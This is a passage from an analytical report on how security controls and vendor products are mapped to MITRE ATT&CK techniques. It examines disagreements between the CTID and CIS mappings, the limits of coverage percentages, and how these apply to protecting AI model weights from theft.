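The difference in ATT&CK versions does not explain the low overlap. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1003 OS Credential Dumping Mappings* lists 21 controls for ATT&CK 9.0, the release that Bodeau and colleagues used, and the two lists still have only the same five in common. The only change by version 14.1 was the addition of SI-2 (Flaw Remediation). Bodeau and colleagues also knew about CTID's mapping, and they say it informed their analysis of ordinary mitigations.

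Much of the disagreement comes from each team's rules. Three of the five controls missing from CTID's list belong to families that CTID excluded. Bodeau and colleagues counted only direct effects, which probably explains why they left out general controls such as CM-2 (Baseline Configuration) and CM-6 (Configuration Settings). They also did not consider sub-techniques, so they had less reason to include CP-9 (System Backup), which seems to be in CTID's list because of a single sub-technique.

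Some of the disagreement may be about labels. Windows Credential Guard uses virtualization to isolate credentials from the rest of the operating system. An analyst could file it under SC-29(1) because it uses virtualization, or under SC-39 (Process Isolation) because it isolates something. Bodeau and colleagues list SC-29(1), while CTID lists SC-39. If both had Credential Guard in mind, they recommend the same defense under different labels. One technique is too small a sample to estimate how far separately made mappings agree, but it shows that a company's list of controls could depend heavily on which mapping it picked.

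Bodeau and colleagues suggest that an organization could prioritize controls with the effect Preclude for a system where confidentiality matters a lot and availability matters little. Model weights seem to fit, since restoring a system quickly does not undo the theft of a copy. For T1003, though, this filter removes only three of the 13 entries (SC-28(1), AU-6 and IR-4(13)) and keeps training and penetration testing. The penetration testing entry is hard to reconcile with the team's rule about direct effects, because a test does not preempt anything until somebody fixes what it finds.

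The 2021 mapping's age is also a problem. MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), which MITRE last changed in October 2025, includes a mitigation that blocks suspicious behavior on individual machines (M1040). The mapping has no entry for that mitigation under T1003, the ID for OS Credential Dumping.

### Written reasons for cloud controls

The Cloud Controls Matrix is the Cloud Security Alliance's catalog of controls for companies that sell or use cloud services. It sorts the controls into 17 domains, similar to the families in SP 800-53. CTID mapped version 4.1 of the matrix to ATT&CK 17.1, which is three major releases newer than the ATT&CK version in the SP 800-53 mapping. CTID's partners on the project were the Alliance, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and JPMorgan Chase.

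The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's cloud mapping lists 792 entries for 57 controls in 13 domains. Identity and access management has 249 entries (31%), infrastructure security has 130, and endpoint management has 104, while supply chain management has 11. A mapped control has 14 entries on average, compared with 47 in the SP 800-53 mapping. This makes the cloud mapping somewhat more selective, though the two catalogs divide their subject differently.

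When Bergeron and Bah announced the mapping, they gave larger figures of more than 900 entries and more than 200 in-scope controls across 17 domains. The whole matrix has 17 domains, including four that CTID excluded, so they probably counted every control in the catalog. The reason for the difference in entries is less clear, but CTID may have removed some, as it did with the SP 800-53 mapping. Users can look up only the 792 entries on the site.

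Every entry has the label "mitigates" and a written comment. The comments vary a lot in usefulness, and those on supply chain entries are among the better ones. CTID maps STA-16, Supply Chain Data Security Assessment, to Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), in which an attacker tampers with a product before it reaches the victim. The comment quotes clause (e) of the control, on software supply chain practices, and singles out software bills of materials, explaining that these inventories of a program's components can help an organization find vulnerable ones.

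A reader can check this argument and disagree with part of it. An inventory helps find a component with a known flaw, but it is much less useful if an attacker has secretly altered a trusted component, because that component will probably be listed under its usual name. A company that reads the comment can see that it needs another measure for that case, such as checking digital signatures.

Another supply chain control, STA-10, has an entry for Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), where an attacker already inside a network breaks into other machines by exploiting flaws in their services. CTID correctly comments that segmenting the network limits this movement, but the clause it quotes covers "documentation and testing" of technical controls. A supplier could document and test a network with no segments, so the entry depends on segmentation that the clause doesn't require. Again, readers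 can notice this only because CTID quoted the clause.

The comments for IAM-16, Authorization Mechanisms, are much worse. CTID repeats one paragraph for at least 40 techniques and sub-techniques without referring to any of them. According to this paragraph, the control makes cloud providers and customers enforce formal approval of user access, and its guidance focuses on measures to "verify authorization and prevent unauthorized access and execution".

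The same paragraph is reasonable for some of these techniques and inadequate for others. It works for Create Cloud Instance (T1578.002), because an attacker who steals an ordinary employee's account cannot start new machines if that account lacks permission. For Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486), usually the last step of a ransomware attack, the attacker may be using an account that is allowed to change the files. For Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), the account may be allowed to read the data and reach the service. Authorization checks would then approve the attacker's actions, unless the organization had already set permissions narrowly enough. A technique-specific explanation would have had to address this.

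A written reason is useful only if it identifies which part of the control helps and how that part affects the particular attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps IAM-14, Strong Authentication, to Domain Accounts (T1078.002), in which an attacker uses a valid account on a company's Windows network. Its comment at least identifies the part that helps, which is the control's requirement for multi-factor authentication.

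The scope decisions have some of the same problems as before. *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), marks human resources as in scope, but the reason listed is that these controls are matters of policy and procedure and therefore out of scope. The table has one human resources control, with 11 entries, so the marking, not the reason, matches what the analysts did. CTID again leaves out the physical protection of equipment, incident response and controls that only monitor.

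It also leaves out the whole domain for change control and configuration management, on the grounds that it is procedural. In the SP 800-53 mapping, only Access Control has more entries than Configuration Management. The controls in the two catalogs differ, so CTID may have had good reason to treat them differently. But depending on which mapping it used, a company could conclude that configuration management helps against almost everything or against nothing.

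### Going from one mapping to another

A company that has to use SP 800-53 might still prefer to start with the cloud mapping, because it is newer and gives reasons. It could look up the cloud controls for a technique, then use a second table to find the corresponding SP 800-53 controls. This method, called chaining, assumes that if a cloud control helps against a technique, a related SP 800-53 control helps too.

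Whether that is true depends on how the two controls are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), usually called IR 8477, sets out NIST's vocabulary for describing these relationships. One option uses set theory and treats each control as a set of contents. Two controls can be equal, one can be a subset or superset of the other, they can intersect (they share some contents, but each has something the other lacks), or they can have no relationship.

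Let C be everything the cloud control requires, N everything the SP 800-53 control requires, and P the part of C that works against the technique. The help carries over if N contains all of P:

| Relationship of C to N | Does the help carry over? |
|---|---|
| Equal | Yes |
| C is a subset of N | Yes, because N requires everything in C and more |
| C is a superset of N | Only if P is in the part that N also requires |
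| C intersects with N | Only if P is in the overlap |
| No relationship | No |

For an attacker who has stolen the password for an account on a company network (T1078.002), the cloud mapping leads to IAM-14. An analyst could easily link IAM-14 to IA-2, since both are about making users prove who they are. The two controls intersect, but IAM-14 also requires multi-factor authentication, while IA-2 also requires the organization to give each user a unique identity and tie it to the programs that run on the user's behalf. The second factor stops the attacker, but IA-2 does not require it, so the chain from T1078.002 through IAM-14 to IA-2 omits that protection. To keep it, the analyst would have to link IAM-14 to IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) as well.

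This mistake is easy to catch for IAM-14 because CTID's comment specifies multi-factor authentication. The comment on IAM-16 does not identify P, so a user would have to work out P for each technique before chaining.

Whether two entries count as "equal" also depends on how they are compared. Scarfone and colleagues ask analysts to record whether they compared the entries' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. In one example, two NIST frameworks have almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one says "users" and the other "individuals". The sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if the frameworks use the two words in the same sense. Comparing results is most relevant for chaining, since the company wants to know what will happen to the attacker. Even then, the values an organization fills in can change the result.

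Many published tables do not record a relationship type. Scarfone and colleagues call a table of bare pairs a concept crosswalk, and recommend it mainly for pointing people to further information. They also have a more detailed style for cases where one control supports another, which can record whether the support is essential or just one way of doing the job. Software can convert "equal", "subset" and "superset" into this style, but not "intersects", because that label does not specify what the two controls share. An expert has to reread both controls, and also has to review any chain of mappings that includes an "intersects" relationship.

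Chaining also tends to make the list of controls longer, because each technique maps to several cloud controls and each of these may map to several more in SP 800-53. Bodeau and colleagues faced a similar problem with the related controls that SP 800-53 names under many of its entries. They decided not to follow those links, because doing so would have brought in a large percentage of the catalog without giving users any more information about effects on attackers.

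Publishers build on one another's mappings. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) starts from CTID's table linking ATT&CK to SP 800-53 and relates techniques such as Data Obfuscation to the framework's own controls. Any weak entry in CTID's table could carry over into the new one. The set theory label is also a poor fit, because the relationship types measure how much content two entries share. Data Obfuscation is something an attacker does, and a firewall rule that blocks it is not a subset or superset of it. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not cover some kinds of relationships, such as those between a technology's components and catalogued threats and countermeasures.

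## The CIS Controls mapping and its coverage percentages

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), one of CTID's partners on the SP 800-53 mapping, has mapped its own catalog, the CIS Controls, to ATT&CK. CIS uses this mapping to calculate what share of attacker techniques its catalog defends against. The best-known result, from a press release (CIS, 2021), is 86%. Defending against a high share of techniques does not guarantee good protection, because an attacker needs only one sequence of techniques that works.

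### The catalog and its three groups

Version 8 of the CIS Controls has 18 controls, which contain 153 safeguards. These names can confuse readers used to SP 800-53, because a CIS control is a broad subject, such as data recovery, closer to an SP 800-53 control family. A safeguard is a specific action, closer to an SP 800-53 control or enhancement.

CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups by cost and difficulty. The first group, IG1, has 56 safeguards that CIS thinks every organization should adopt. IG2 adds 74 and IG3 adds the last 23. IG1 has no safeguards from the controls on network monitoring, application software security and penetration testing. Netwrix's *CIS Implementation Group 1 (IG1)* describes those controls as dependent on a company's size, resources and maturity.

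CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* ties the groups to the expected sophistication of an organization's attackers, the importance of what it is protecting, and the harm it anticipates. An AI developer defending its model weights against skilled attackers would rate high on all three, so it would presumably need all 153 safeguards and would use the groups only to decide which to implement first.

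### Mapping individual safeguards

Mapping techniques to individual safeguards can preserve distinctions that CTID loses by mapping them to whole SP 800-53 controls. For example, Safeguard 6.5 requires multi-factor authentication for administrative access. An analyst can link that requirement to remote logins with stolen credentials (T1021.004), whereas CTID could record only IA-2.

But some safeguards are very general. Under Safeguard 4.1, an organization establishes and maintains a secure configuration process for its devices and software and reviews the documentation every year, according to *Key Takeaways for Control 4* by the security company Tripwire. Tripwire lists the safeguard's function as Govern, which is much broader than blocking a particular attack. Yet CIS found 4.1 the most effective safeguard against all five attack types it studied.

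Curtis Dukes, an executive vice president at CIS, explained this result in an interview with Tim Erlin of Tripwire. He said many attacks succeed because of misconfigurations, such as unneeded open ports or users with access to data they do not use. The protection comes from the settings an organization chooses, so his explanation supports careful configuration but does not show that a documented process stops these attacks. The mappings for CM-2 and CM-6 in CTID's table have the same problem.

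CIS publishes recommended settings separately, in guides called CIS Benchmarks. Jarose's *Cyber-Attack Defense* describes a mapping of the Windows 10 guide to the same five attack types. The mapping links 74% of the guide's recommendations to at least one ransomware technique, and 59% to at least one technique used in targeted intrusions. These percentages are shares of the recommendations, not of the techniques, so they don't measure coverage. The figure would be 100% even if every recommendation in a guide addressed the same single technique.

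The mapping of settings is also hard to use. A researcher at Tripwire found that the latest Windows 10 guide no longer included it, so he linked the guides to techniques through the safeguards. He called the result "a rough mapping", which seems fair given how general safeguards like 4.1 are.

### How CIS calculates the percentages

The percentages come from the Community Defense Model, which CIS first published in 2020 and revised in September 2021. Version 2.0 works in four steps:

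1. CIS picks the most important attack types from industry reports on real incidents. Dukes puts the number of data sources at 35. The five types are malware, ransomware, web application hacking, insider privilege and misuse, and targeted intrusions.
2. It writes each type as an attack pattern, meaning a set of ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques.
3. It uses a table called the master mapping to find which safeguards defend against each technique. Like CTID, CIS started from the mitigations that ATT&CK attaches to techniques.
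4. It calculates coverage for the pattern, first with the safeguards of IG1 and then with all 153.

CIS also does this calculation for the whole of ATT&CK, independent of any attack type. With only the 56 safeguards of IG1 in place, the results are:

| Set of techniques | Coverage by IG1 |
|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Insider privilege and misuse | 86% |
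| Targeted intrusions | 83% |
| All five types combined | 77% |
| All of ATT&CK | 74% |

With all 153 safeguards, coverage rises to 92% for ransomware, 91% for the five types combined and 86%, the headline figure, for all of ATT&CK.

This figure is easy to misstate. HSToday reported that the CIS Controls defend against 86% of the top five attack types, but 86% of five is 4.3, so the figure can't be a share of attack types.

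The remaining 14% of techniques have no safeguard. If the same share held for the current release of ATT&CK, that would be about 99 of its 706 techniques and sub-techniques. According to a summary on Tripwire's site, the model's appendices list the techniques that CIS could not map in 2021. That list is probably more useful to an AI developer than the percentage.

### What counts as defended

Before releasing version 2.0, CIS explained that it would include only techniques that a safeguard could mitigate or detect. Detection alone is therefore enough for a technique to be included, whereas CTID tries to leave out controls that only monitor. Dukes described the measures to Erlin as preventive, so CIS may have relied on detection for only a few techniques. However, the percentages do not separate mitigation from detection, and an alert about stolen weights is of limited use once the thief has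 a copy.

One mapped safeguard appears to be enough for a technique to count as covered, since the calculation sets no minimum for the number of safeguards or their strength. A safeguard that addresses a technique IG1 already covers adds nothing to the figure, even if it is much stronger than the one in IG1. The figure therefore understates what IG2 and IG3 add. Together they contain 97 safeguards, almost two thirds of the catalog, but raise coverage of ATT&CK by only 12 percentage points. Organizations facing sophisticated attackers should not stop at IG1, and CIS does not conclude that they can.

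The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are implemented well. CIS referred to "properly implementing" them when it presented the first edition's results. Suppose a company has 200 administrator accounts and requires multi-factor authentication on 198 of them. The model would count the safeguard as either fully implemented or absent, even though an attacker could still target the two accounts without it.

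Coverage can also understate a safeguard's value. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, an article written from CIS's side, notes that an inventory of devices and software may not appear in ATT&CK as a defensive measure, although other safeguards depend on it. For example, a company can't patch a server it has forgotten about. A company that chose safeguards only for the techniques they cover could end up without an inventory.

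The percentages also change with the method. In the first edition, IG1 defended against about 62% of ATT&CK techniques and 100% of those in the insider pattern. Fourteen months later, the figures were 74% and 86%. CIS had revised the safeguards, started counting sub-techniques, added more threat reports and become stricter about which techniques a safeguard gets credit for. Because it made these changes together, comparing the two editions doesn't show whether IG1 became better or worse at stopping insiders.

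### Why 86% coverage can leave a way in

Suppose stealing model weights takes three stages: getting into the network, reaching the weights and copying them out. Attackers have seven techniques for each stage and can combine them freely, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible attack paths. Suppose also that a mapped safeguard always stops its technique, which is a generous assumption.

Company A has safeguards against six of the seven techniques in every stage. Company B has safeguards against all seven techniques for copying the weights out, but none against the techniques in other stages.

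| | Open techniques: getting in | Open techniques: reaching the weights | Open techniques: copying them out | Coverage | Open paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18/21 = 86% | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Company B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7/21 = 33% | 7 × 7 × 0 = 0 |

An attacker who finds Company A's one open path steals its weights. Company B keeps its weights despite having much lower coverage. Coverage depends on the total number of open techniques, but the number of open paths is the product of the number of open techniques at each stage, so there are no open paths if any stage has no open techniques.

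Company A's safeguards are still worth having. An attacker who picked a path at random would fail 342 times out of 343, and a criminal who tries only a few common methods may well move on to another victim. The 86% is much less reassuring against a skilled group that wants this company's weights in particular and can spend months looking for the open path. Company B relies on seven safeguards that must never fail. In practice a company would want strong defenses at more than one stage, because safeguards fail and attackers develop new techniques.

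A company can't tell from CIS's published percentages which of these positions it is in. An attack pattern is a set of techniques, and it does not record which are alternatives and which must follow one another. According to Government Technology, the ransomware figure refers to techniques that attackers "have been observed using". CIS collected these from reports on many attacks, so a lot of them must be alternatives. Jarose defines a pattern as the techniques "required to execute an attack", but if an attack required all of them, blocking any one would stop it, and 78% coverage of ransomware would be far more than anyone needed.

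### The case for the model

CIS designed the model mainly to help organizations decide what to do first. Most can't afford all 153 safeguards at once. The model gives them a reason to start with the 56 cheapest and easiest, known as IG1, since these address about three quarters of the techniques in ATT&CK. CIS's guide to the cost of IG1, *The Cost of Cyber Defense* (2025), lets a small organization compare the expense with the claimed benefit.

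Dukes also argues that the model improves on how CIS used to choose its recommendations, when community members would meet and share stories of the threats they had seen. Now CIS can cite data, which limits the influence of any one person's opinion, and companies don't each have to read the same threat reports and translate them into actions. This is a better way to decide which attacks matter, but experts still judge whether a given safeguard defends against a given technique, and the incident data do not test those judgments.

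CIS also responds to the problem of attack paths by arguing that defending the early stages of an attack, such as getting in and gaining higher privileges, limits what can follow. Dukes similarly told Erlin that the aim is to mitigate or break up an attack pattern. This argument rightly considers whole attacks, but to support it, CIS would have to show that the safeguards close every technique in some early stage, or at least every one that attackers commonly use there. An overall percentage can't show that. The argument is also weaker for insiders, who start with legitimate access and can skip the first stage. For an AI developer, an employee who is allowed to read the weights may be one of the hardest cases.

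Dukes told Government Technology that the model is "not a magic bullet or a perfect system". The press release is less careful and calls the CIS Controls "highly effective" based on the coverage figures.

### Who made the mapping, and how old it is

CIS publishes the controls, chose the attack types, made the mapping and calculated the results. According to the model's page (CIS, 2021), the security experts who help create the CIS Controls also help apply the model. Their knowledge of the safeguards is useful, but they have an interest in a good result. Dukes said in the press release that version 2.0 had "increased our confidence" in the first edition's conclusions. That confidence would be better supported if a separate team had done the second round, or if CIS had compared break-ins at organizations with and without IG1.

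The threat data are not fully independent of CIS either. CIS has contributed for 13 years to one of the main sources, Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). CIS also used data from its own information-sharing center for state and local governments. This is a smaller concern, since contributing incident data does not let CIS decide which safeguards work. CIS also publishes the master mapping for download, so outsiders can check individual entries.

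Anyone who does so will be working with an old table. The master mapping links version 8 of the CIS Controls to ATT&CK 8.2, and the copy that Tripwire's researcher used has a file name dated May 26, 2021. CIS (2024) posted the mapping again in May 2024, still for ATT&CK 8.2. ATT&CK has since reached version 20, so the 86% applies to a version 12 major releases old. The CIS tool for browsing the Controls also shows a newer version, 8.1.

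In its June 2026 webinar *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), CIS announced version 3.0 of the model for release that year. The main addition is a way to see when in an attack a safeguard stops the attacker. If CIS reports coverage separately for each stage and lists the techniques that remain open there, a company could begin to look for complete attack paths. It would still have to work out which open techniques an attacker could combine on its own systems.

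## Mappings of vendor security products

Companies usually implement controls with products they buy. To meet SI-4 (System Monitoring), for example, a company that uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) might turn on GuardDuty, Amazon's service for detecting attacks. CTID has mapped the security features of five products directly to ATT&CK: the cloud platforms AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the office suite Microsoft 365, and Intel vPro, a line of processors for business computers. In these mappings, CTID also grades how well each feature works against each technique, which it does not do in the SP 800-53 mapping.

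*Security Stack Mappings*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), describes the AWS mapping as "independent data" on which Amazon features are most useful against the attacks an organization cares about. An AI developer that had already chosen its controls could use such data to decide which features to turn on. CTID does not sell the products, but it gets most of its information about them from the companies that do.

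### How CTID scores a product feature

Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview* sets out five steps:

1. Analysts list the product's security features, which they find in the vendor's documentation.
2. They read the documentation on each feature to work out what it does.
3. They go through ATT&CK and pick the techniques and sub-techniques that the feature can mitigate.
4. They score the feature against each one.
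5. They record the scores and comments in a mapping file.

The mappings rely on documentation, and no step involves running an attack. Amazon Cognito, an AWS service that handles sign-ins for apps, can block logins that use leaked passwords or come from unusual places. Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) gives it a partial score for protecting cloud accounts. The analysts scored it conservatively because there was "insufficient detail" on how these capabilities work, so it might have scored higher with better documentation.

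The Azure mapping covers more than 45 features. In its release announcement, *Center for Threat-Informed Defense Releases New Control Mappings*, MITRE described such work as "labor intensive and often subjective." Microsoft took part in the project. Its engineers presumably know more about Azure than the public documentation contains, but they also have an interest in how Azure scores.

CTID does not map every feature. Its *Amazon Web Services Security Control Mappings to MITRE ATT&CK®* explains that the first AWS mapping left out Audit Manager because this service only collects evidence from other services for audits. This is a sensible rule, and a similar one for SP 800-53 might have removed some of the entries for very general controls.

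A feature can have scores in three categories. Protect is for preventing a technique or minimizing its impact, detect is for noticing it, and respond is for dealing with it after it has succeeded. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* defines three scores in each category:

| Score | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low coverage, whatever the other factors | Low or uncertain coverage | Gives analysts more information about the attack |
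| Partial | Medium to high coverage; operates every few hours or days | Medium to high coverage; operates every few hours or days, or has unknown or mediocre accuracy or timing | Contains the attack, for example by disabling an account |
| Significant | High coverage; operates within seconds or a few minutes | High coverage; few false alarms and few missed attacks; operates within seconds or a few minutes | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware |

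"Coverage" here means how much of a single technique's behavior the feature addresses, judged from ATT&CK's description and procedure examples. The CIS percentages use the word differently. Accuracy matters only for detection. The definitions leave some cases to the analyst's judgment. For example, a protective feature with medium coverage that works instantly doesn't exactly fit either "partial" or "significant".

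Scores in different categories are not comparable. For an AI developer worried about theft of its model weights, a significant respond score could be worth less than a partial protect score.

### GuardDuty's scores

GuardDuty looks for suspicious activity in an AWS customer's logs and network traffic and raises alerts, which AWS calls findings. The December 2024 mapping from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has 69 entries for it. All are in the detect category, with 56 partial scores, 13 minimal and none significant. These five are typical of the range:

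| Technique | Score | CTID's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brute Force (T1110) | Minimal | Detects password guessing only over certain protocols |
| Proxy (T1090), routing traffic through other machines | Minimal | Detects only one kind of proxy, the anonymity network Tor |
| Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041), sending data out over the connection used to control a machine | Minimal | Relies on unusual traffic volume, with unknown accuracy and coverage |
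| Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Partial | Four findings may flag it, including unusual traffic volume |
| Defacement (T1491) | Partial | No finding flags it specifically, but other alerts should help reduce the harm |

The comments on Brute Force and Proxy are very useful because they show a buyer exactly what GuardDuty would miss. The score for T1041 follows the rubric, which assigns a minimal score to uncertain coverage. The score for Defacement is harder to justify. CTID infers that GuardDuty would help and caps the score at partial because this is an assumption, but assumed coverage seems uncertain too.

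The GuardDuty entries separate some techniques that the SP 800-53 mapping treats alike, such as Scheduled Transfer (T1029) and Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030). GuardDuty has a minimal score for T1029 and no entry for T1030. This makes sense because an alert for unusual volume would probably miss data sent in small pieces.

But even a high score applies only where the company uses the feature. Cognito has a significant protect score for Brute Force because it supports multi-factor authentication. That protects accounts that sign in through Cognito, but not an engineer's remote login to a training server that doesn't use Cognito.

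### From sub-techniques to a whole technique

An analyst who scores a whole technique has to combine the scores of its sub-techniques. Under the rubric, a feature that gives significant protection against most of the sub-techniques, and against the procedure examples, should get a significant score. If it protects against only a minority of the sub-techniques, the score should be lower, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense leaves the size of the reduction to "the discretion of the assessor".

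GuardDuty has a partial score for one sub-technique of Unsecured Credentials (T1552) and a minimal score for another. CTID gives the whole technique a minimal score because GuardDuty covers only a minority of its sub-techniques. GuardDuty also covers a minority of the sub-techniques of Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), with a partial score for only one of the three, but CTID gives that whole technique a partial score. The analyst may have given more weight to the procedure examples for T1048, but the comment includes no explanation. A company that reads only the scores for whole techniques would think GuardDuty does better against T1048, although its best sub-technique score is partial for both.

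The differences between scores for Amazon Inspector, which checks systems for known flaws and weak settings, are harder to justify. CTID gives it a minimal score for At (Linux), a way of scheduling programs on Linux, partly because the relevant check works only on Linux. This is a strange objection because the sub-technique exists only on Linux. For RC Scripts, which run when Unix-like systems start, CTID describes the same check in almost the same words but omits the objection and gives a partial score.

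The rubric also advises against minimal scores for sub-techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends leaving out an entry if a feature could technically help but nobody would use it for that purpose. The Azure mapping nevertheless has many minimal scores for sub-techniques, especially for Microsoft Sentinel, a service that searches logs for signs of attack. More than 20 Sentinel entries rely at least partly on one query that looks for commands from the hacking toolkit Empire. They include entries for keylogging, remote logins over SSH and stealing credentials from memory.

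CTID acknowledges this, and notes in most of the comments that the query "does not address other procedures". But anyone who counts techniques with at least one entry would credit Sentinel with every technique mapped to that query, even though an attacker who used a different toolkit would avoid the query for all of them.

### How the product mappings age

None of the five mappings follows the current ATT&CK release, version 20. The newest releases listed by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense and on its separate Azure page are:

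| Product | ATT&CK release | Major releases behind |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 16.1 | 4 |
| Azure | 16.1 | 4 |
| Google Cloud | 16.1 | 4 |
| Intel vPro | 15.1 | 5 |
| Microsoft 365 | 14.1 | 6 |

CTID's Azure page lists a version of the mapping for ATT&CK 16.1, dated April 26, 2025, although CTID's overview page still gave 8.2 in September 2025. The original mapping was already one release behind when it came out. According to Microsoft's *MITRE ATT&CK mappings released for built-in Azure security controls* (2021), ATT&CK 9 appeared in the middle of the project and the team stayed with version 8. Microsoft said it was working on an update to version 9, but CTID's Azure page lists no version between 8.2 and 16.1.

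CTID's Microsoft 365 mapping also predates a change to the ATT&CK labels that show which platforms a technique works on. Version 16 replaced the labels for Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace with two broader ones, Identity Provider and Office Suite, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Users who filter current techniques by platform therefore won't find the old labels.

A recent version number doesn't guarantee that someone has reviewed every entry. Bergeron wrote that the AWS update, which covered more than three years of changes to ATT&CK, took under six weeks. The AWS file still calls T1046 "Network Service Scanning" and T1070 "Indicator Removal on Host", while the Azure mapping for the same ATT&CK release uses the newer names, "Network Service Discovery" and "Indicator Removal". The old names do little harm in themselves, but they suggest that CTID carried over parts of the 2021 mapping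 without much editing.

The products change too. AWS's *Retired finding types*, in the documentation for its China regions, lists findings that GuardDuty no longer generates. Three of them still appear as reasons in CTID's GuardDuty entries. One of the three, for unusual reads from Amazon's S3 storage service, appears in 13 entries. These include the entry for Data from Cloud Storage Object (T1530), a technique that would apply to an attacker copying model weights out of S3.

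The remaining findings in the T1530 entry all depend on the attacker connecting from a suspicious address, through Tor, or from an operating system made for penetration testing. An attacker with stolen credentials, an ordinary laptop and a clean internet address would trigger none of them. GuardDuty may still catch this attacker, because CTID's entry for T1567 cites a finding, omitted from the T1530 entry, for anomalous account behavior. But the reasons in the T1530 entry no longer support its partial score very well.

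AWS has also added features that the mapping omits. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty* records new findings for stolen temporary credentials and for attacks with several stages. It also records a plan called AI Protection, added in July 2026. AI Protection covers two of Amazon's AI services and looks for unusual use of models, attackers running up a customer's bill, and prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into a model's input. All of these concern the use of a model, so despite its name, AI Protection may not detect someone copying the weights.

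The vPro mapping describes how Windows 11 with Microsoft Defender, and the security product CrowdStrike Falcon, use features in Intel's processors. The processor provides the mapped protection only if the software on the machine uses those features.

### Vendors' own coverage claims

Many vendors advertise their ATT&CK coverage. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found at least 19 that used ATT&CK in their marketing. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often choose products based on these advertisements and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

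The team studied products that monitor individual computers (endpoints) for attacks. These products mostly use rules that each search for a particular behavior and are labeled with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The team collected the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, in October 2022 and compared the labels with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK 11. They left out sub-techniques, which the vendors rarely used as labels.

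| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 | 100 | 92 |
| Coverage | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Coverage by high-risk rules only | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

Vendors give rules risk scores so that analysts know which alerts to look at first. Splunk and Elastic lose about half of their coverage without the low- and medium-risk rules, whose alerts busy analysts may never get to. Sigma, a public collection of rules, had higher coverage (79%), but this also fell when Virkud and colleagues removed the less critical rules.

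None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, and this was often reasonable. The researchers judged that 21 had no effective detection method, in many cases because MITRE had warned of false alarms or other difficulties. Another 13 take place on systems other than endpoints. Some of the 53 are relevant to the theft of weights, such as Hardware Additions (T1200), where an attacker connects a device to a computer or network, and Data from Removable Media (T1025). A vendor could write a poor rule for each of the 53 and advertise higher coverage, but its customers would mostly get more false alarms.

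### Different labels for the same attack

The team also checked whether vendors label the same threat in the same way. They found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a known software flaw, that rules from at least two products named explicitly. For 19 of these, no two products had a technique in common. Only one threat had identical labels. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%.

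This is not quite the rate at which products label the same event differently, because one vendor may have written a rule for a group of attackers' phishing emails while another wrote one for the same group's malware. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also looked for rules that would fire on the same event. They give a few examples but no overall rate.

In one example, an attacker tries to take over another program's privileges by using the Windows command line to send text to a named pipe, a channel between programs. A single command would trigger rules in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label it Access Token Manipulation (T1134), while Splunk labels it Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) and Create or Modify System Process (T1543). All three labels are fair, since the attacker uses the command line to obtain an access token.

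Differences in labeling could also mislead an investigator. Splunk and Elastic have nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labels the behavior Application Layer Protocol (T1071), which attackers use to control a machine, while Splunk labels it Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), which they use to steal data. An AI developer with Splunk might think someone was stealing its model weights, while one with Elastic would probably look for a compromised machine. If each then looked up controls for the technique in its alert, they would start from different entries in the mapping.

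MITRE staff told the researchers that they advise against treating techniques as a checklist, and one argued that varied labels could be a good thing. Varied labels are reasonable when an experienced analyst uses them to understand an alert, but they are a problem for anyone comparing coverage percentages, because a product can gain or lose a technique just by being labeled differently.

### Later evidence on coverage

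The rules in the study are now four years old, so the percentages don't describe what these products cover today. Later work has mostly looked at what coverage figures leave out. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports figures from the security vendor CardinalOps on SIEMs, the systems companies use to collect and search their logs. CardinalOps also found that 13% of rules on average could never fire, because of problems such as missing log fields. CardinalOps sells help with detection gaps, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but any tally of labels would count a rule that can never fire as coverage.

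CTID has started to measure detection in more detail. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) divides a technique into implementations, meaning distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, by editing the Registry, or with a command-line tool, and a rule that catches one of these may miss the others. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, whereas an ordinary coverage chart would show the technique as covered.

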